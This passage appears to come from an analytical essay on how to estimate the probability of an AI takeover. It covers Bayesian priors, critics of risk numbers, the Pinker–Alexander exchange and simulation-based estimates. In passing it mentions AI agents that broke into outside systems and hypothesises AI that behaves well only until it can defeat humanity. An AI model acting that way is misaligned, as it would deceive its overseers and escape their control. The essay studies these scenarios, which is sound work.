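or about 0.5% a year, even though the actual number is zero. The true rate could be higher. If near-misses occur at random and a fifth of them leave no survivors, those who do survive will on average have seen only 80% as many as they should expect.

Nobody can yet do this calculation for AI. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 could count as distant near-misses, but there is no basis for estimating what fraction of such incidents would end in a takeover.

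### From test scores to takeover

The early forecasters were wrong partly because they read too much into success at a single task. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood how to play great chess would understand the core of human intelligence. The computer that eventually beat the world chess champion couldn't do anything else. Forecasters who revise their dates whenever AI passes a test early could be repeating the mistake.

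The systems that surprised forecasters on mathematics also improved at programming, translation and answering exam questions, which weakens the parallel with Deep Blue. Alexander cites a study in which a single general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any benchmark. Early success on several tests is therefore better evidence of general progress than Deep Blue's victory was. But nearly all of these tests have checkable answers, and agents still do much worse at open-ended research.

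Experts' errors in predicting benchmark results justify giving more weight to early dates for skills that are easy to test, and less to claims that AI will never do a specific task. They also justify widening the range of dates for human-level AI to include both earlier and later ones, since decades of predictions from the same field gave dates that were too early.

Errors in earlier forecasts of AI progress don't show how to correct forecasts of takeover. A superforecaster who underestimated how well AI would do on mathematics tests might double her probability that superintelligence arrives within a few years. But no resolved question has tested her estimate of the chance that it would then take control from humanity, and she could just as easily have overestimated that chance as underestimated it.

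## The objection that rival forecasts are as well supported

No result has yet tested anyone's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, so every high estimate faces the same objection. A sceptic can accept everything known about AI's progress and misbehaviour and still argue that it fits several futures about equally well. The world in 2026 could look much the same whether it is heading for an intelligence explosion in 2028, fast but steady progress, or a plateau that begins in 2028. If so, someone who puts the probability of an imminent takeover at 50% must have got most of that number from their starting assumptions.

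### How the same evidence can widen a disagreement

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The evidence is a year of rapid progress on AI benchmarks, which is equally likely before an intelligence explosion and under steady progress, but much less likely if AI has reached a plateau.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Prior × probability | Probability afterwards |
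|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 16% |
| Fast but steady progress | 45% | 0.5 | 22.5% | 70% |
| Plateau | 45% | 0.1 | 4.5% | 14% |

The products add up to 32%, and dividing each by 32% gives the last column. The probability of an explosion has risen by more than half, so the benchmark results are relevant to it. But the whole increase comes from the fall in the probability of a plateau. The odds of an explosion against steady progress are still 2 to 9, since they were 10 to 45 before the results and are 5 to 22.5 after them.

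Suppose a second forecaster starts with 45% on an explosion and 10% on steady progress. The same evidence raises these probabilities to 70% and 16%. The gap between the two forecasters' probabilities of an explosion has grown from 35 percentage points to 55, although neither has made a mistake. Each can also claim that events have supported their view.

To reach even odds between an explosion and steady progress, the first forecaster would need evidence that is 4.5 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if progress stays steady. Nothing observed so far is nearly that strong. With the illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.5 used earlier, the acceleration inside Anthropic would move the odds only from 2:9 to 3:9.

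Even if the evidence supports rival forecasts equally well, their probabilities can still differ because their priors can differ. The dispute is then about the priors, and the base rates are too weak to settle it.

### From the Singularity Institute to the policy debate

In 2010 Alexander Kruel raised an early version of this objection on the website LessWrong, addressing the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). He asked whether its arguments started from facts or only built models on top of other models, and why other well-known people who had thought about superhuman AI weren't equally alarmed. Kruel interviewed AI researchers in 2011 and 2012, and their answers are one of the three main groups of forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser examined.

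Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in 2012 why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute. He thought its scenario needed far more things to be true at once than its supporters realised. He also described a rival future in which advanced AI would be a "tool" that displays an answer, as Google Maps displays a route, and people would decide what to do. Companies have since chosen to build agents that act for themselves, which makes this rival forecast less plausible. Karnofsky had changed his mind by 2016, when he made the risks of AI a priority at Open Philanthropy.

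The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) developed the complaint into a systematic argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on forecasts that nobody can justify to a reasonable sceptic, though they don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise.

An insurer can justify a forecast by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no reference class that bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable theory. For asteroids, thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and nuclear test data help to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has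 a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

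Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can identify the better forecasters of rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better forecaster needs on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under the logarithmic scoring rule.

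Fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones, because luck then affects them equally. Roughly 100,000 are enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event in the test has a true probability below 1%. Such a test could in principle identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. But it would have to use events such as earthquakes or bankruptcies, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to AI.

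### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers could take "negligible" to mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

She also argued that forecasts can be useful without an obvious reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. As late as 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. This is good evidence that a probability estimate can be useful when experts disagree. However, these forecasters knew that Russia had taken Crimea in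 2014 and could see its troops gathering at the border, whereas forecasters of an AI takeover have much less evidence to use.

One of Hickman's examples makes a better case for numbers than she intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million. He gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These three numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already makes today's risk at least

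0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

which is ten times what he said. If he had called extinction practically impossible, called the attack unlikely, and added that it would worry him, nobody could have noticed the problem.

Consistent numbers can still be wrong, so this doesn't answer the complaint that the estimates are unreliable. But it does count against forecasters keeping their numbers out of the debate, because a policymaker who hears forecasts only in words can't even check whether they are consistent with each other.

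### Theories that agree until the end

A theory of AI takeover could meet the objection by correctly predicting something that its rivals don't. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory has never done this, and that it is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligent systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would make them behave in a friendly way, but claimed afterwards that their theory was compatible with both.

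Barnett and colleagues write that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. They think the same applies to AI. Millions of people use it every day and rarely, if ever, catch it planning to kill anyone.

All three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin their essay by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their financial interest in the risk being small is a good reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

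The reassuring theory can be just as hard to test, which weakens the argument. Suppose one theory is that AI systems will behave well however capable they become, and another is that they will behave well until they can defeat us. Both predict friendly chatbots in 2026, so seeing friendly chatbots has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither theory. If the second theory can't be tested until AI systems can defeat us, neither can the first. Cookies seem safe because people have brought food to work countless times and almost nobody has died of it, but we have no such record for AI systems that could take over the world.

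Both sides also make claims that researchers can test earlier. Barnett and colleagues think training closely controls what an AI cares about, much as a child raised among people who all condemn lending at interest will probably condemn it too. If so, harmful behaviour should become rarer as developers correct it, even in unfamiliar situations and when a model can't tell it is being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares expect only a loose connection between what developers want and what they get, so new failures should keep appearing as models gain abilities. A decade of results in either direction would be informative, though none would come from a system strong enough to resist correction.

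In the forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter objects that logical arguments count, not just experiments, and that a lack of examples in weaker systems is no reason to dismiss a danger that can arise only in very capable ones. This is correct. Fermi, for example, rightly expected his pile to produce a chain reaction that none of his earlier readings had shown. But he had measured the quantities he used in his calculation, whereas nobody has been able to measure the premises behind the arguments about an AI's goals, including the counting argument.

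### Estimates with uncertain inputs

Some writers try to include the uncertainty of the inputs in the calculation. In a 2022 essay, Alex Bates took Carlsmith's chain of six conditional probabilities and replaced each number with a spread of answers from people familiar with the subject. A computer picked one answer for each step at random, multiplied the six together, and repeated this many times. Most of the products were small, and Bates's headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%.

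A simpler version shows why the result can come out so low. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the probability of each step is either 20% or 95%, with an even chance of each. A typical run has three low numbers and three high ones:

0.20³ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.7%

The average probability of a step is 57.5%, so the average result over all runs is

0.575⁶ ≈ 3.6%

The average is about five times the typical result because in a few runs almost every number is high. One run in 64 has six high numbers and gives a risk of 74%.

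Bates summarised his runs with a geometric mean, which stays close to the typical result. As with Freitas-Groff's estimates, the arithmetic mean is a better guide to the probability of a catastrophe. His 1.6% therefore describes the typical combination of opinions better than it describes the probability of disaster. Picking the answer for each step separately also lowers the average if people who give a high answer for one step tend to give high answers for the others.

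A simulation can also vary its inputs thousands of times and still use the wrong equation, which was titotal's objection to the timing model behind *AI 2027*. Bates's calculation has the same limitation. Every run uses Carlsmith's six steps, so it leaves out any route to disaster that avoids one of them.

The possibility that a model is wrong matters most for very low estimates. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is badly mistaken, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is

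0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

or six times what the model says. The same allowance would reduce an estimate of 50% only to 48%. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's remark that this kind of uncertainty often dominates when a risk is improbable but very serious. They reply that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, so the 5% has to be a guess. That is true, but a forecaster who leaves the allowance out is guessing that it is zero.

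### Does the objection also undermine low estimates?

Many people who reject high estimates are confident that the risk is tiny. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* criticizes AI researchers for putting probabilities on events without the "ability or framework" to do so. If that is right, the same criticism applies to an estimate of 0.1%.

The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan gave a typical low estimate in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a conversation published by Mounk. He couldn't rule out that AI will destroy humanity, but he compared the possibility to aliens landing tomorrow and called it "a made-up risk" that people know from films. But several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, whereas nobody is trying to bring aliens here. Mounk also points out that Kaplan has argued that we may already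 have something like AGI. Kaplan's confidence must then come mainly from doubting that superintelligence would be sudden and unfriendly, the parts of the claim for which the evidence is weakest.

Other low estimates come from explaining why people are afraid. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier technologies or trends that many people expected to destroy civilisation. It finds no popular fears of this kind in the early Industrial Revolution, and suggests that something about modern society makes them spread. If this is correct, and people would be afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear has a likelihood ratio of about 1. We should then keep whatever probability we had before we heard about the fear, which need not be low. The article also says that each prediction has its own reasoning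 and should be evaluated separately.

How much evidence a confident estimate needs depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 81 in favour of the claim to reach 90%, or 111 against it to reach 0.1%. Nobody has evidence that strong in either direction. But someone who starts at 0.1% needs no evidence to stay there, which is why so much of the argument is about the proper starting point.

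Someone who knows little about the question would more naturally arrive at a fairly low estimate than a high one, because the claim of a sudden, imminent and unfriendly superintelligence has four parts and fails if any one of them is false. Giving each part an even chance, conditional on the earlier ones, yields about 6%. To reach 50%, the four probabilities would have to average about 84%. The result does depend on how one divides up the claim.

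It doesn't lead to a number as low as 0.1%, which would require the four probabilities to average about 18% or one of them to be extremely small. Timing is the most plausible candidate. The calendar-year version of Davidson's model gives a 0.8% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, and multiplying that by even chances of suddenness and unfriendliness would give 0.2%. But that model doesn't account for what AI systems can already do. A sceptic who thinks the risk is tiny over the whole century can't rely on the short deadline, and needs a reason to expect that superintelligence is impossible or that people would keep control of it.

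### The burden of proof

On 20 September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about the risk. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling competitive debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and suggesting that bets should concern predictions people can verify. He apologised for any offence but still considered most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

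*哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, summarises the rest of the letter. Pinker thinks scenarios such as an AI that sacrifices humanity to make paperclips rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

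Alexander replied that the "default hypothesis" should be that each generation of AI will be better than the last, so anyone who expects progress to stop below human level has to explain why it would stop there. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander cited a 2017 parody that uses similar reasoning to argue that machines can never be larger than people. A snake is long but not tall, so size isn't a single quantity either, yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

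The parody is a good answer to the idea that "more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning, but not to Pinker's point about the need for observation and experiment, which could slow an AI down however clever it was. That point bears mainly on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive, since slow experiments are one of the known bottlenecks. Alexander's proposed default also covers only part of the claim. Steady improvement from one model to the next is a reason to expect AI to surpass people eventually, but not to expect a sudden jump or hostile goals.

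Pinker (2026) returned to the argument on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, beginning with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, was then about six weeks away. But the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later than 2027, and Alexander's estimate has no deadline. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be much stronger evidence against the scenario's timing than against Alexander's estimate of the risk.

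Others place the burden of proof on those who predict disaster. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) considers Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis that anyone who builds a superintelligence will cause everyone's death, and calls it an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. That standard is reasonable for their thesis, but less clearly so for an estimate that the chance of that outcome is 5%, because the claim that the chance is far below 5% also needs support.

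Narayanan and Kapoor base their version on policy instead. They discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk. For example, people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and a high estimate can become a sign of loyalty to a group. They find the reasons for underestimates less persuasive and leave them out, on the grounds that only high estimates are being used to justify limits on people's freedom. But many areas of regulation put the burden of proof on the company selling the product. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it.

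Either rule can be sensible, depending on which mistake would be worse, but neither is a way to estimate a probability. A government that refuses to restrict AI for lack of proof hasn't found that AI is probably safe, just as a court that acquits a defendant for lack of proof hasn't found that he is probably innocent.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the related point that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they promise to defend this in a later essay. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. If no method can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know which policies would raise it.

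### Giving a range instead of a number

A forecaster who can't justify a single number could give a range, which would be more informative. In a note to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that standard scoring rules assume each person has one true probability in mind, but people tend to have a wide range. The rules reward reporting the average, so someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible would report 2.8%, even though three of the four values are 1% or lower.

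Philosophers call this approach "imprecise probability". It represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities and updates each of them on the evidence. In the three-way example above, suppose the prior for an explosion is anywhere from 1% to 30%, and steady progress and a plateau share the rest equally. After the same year of rapid progress, the range runs from 1.7% to 42%. It is wider because the evidence against a plateau raised the upper end by more than the lower end. It would become narrow only if much stronger evidence pushed both ends close to 0% or both close to 100%.

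A range also needs defensible limits. Someone whose range runs from 0% to 100% can never learn from experience, because any evidence short of proof leaves the range unchanged. Choosing 0.1% instead of 0.001% as the lower limit takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a single number, though a mistake about the limit usually does less damage.

Forecasters should also state what they assume people will do about the danger. Another commenter on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor compares AI with an asteroid that people could probably deflect. The chance that the asteroid kills everyone is low if they try and high if they don't, so a low estimate that assumes they will try is no argument for doing nothing. For AI, doing nothing is much harder to define, because companies work to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about the risk simply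 because one expects a stronger response.

Policymakers can still act on a range of estimates. Suppose they put the risk between 0.1% and 20%, and a safety measure would cut it in half. If the measure costs 0.01% as much as the catastrophe would, it is worth adopting even at the lower end, where it reduces the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If it costs 1% as much, it is worth adopting only when the risk is above 2%, so the range doesn't show whether to adopt it. Independent oversight of the kind Pinker recommends may well be one of the cheap measures. Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow down AI, which would cost far more, so people who accept the same range could still disagree about whether to sign it.
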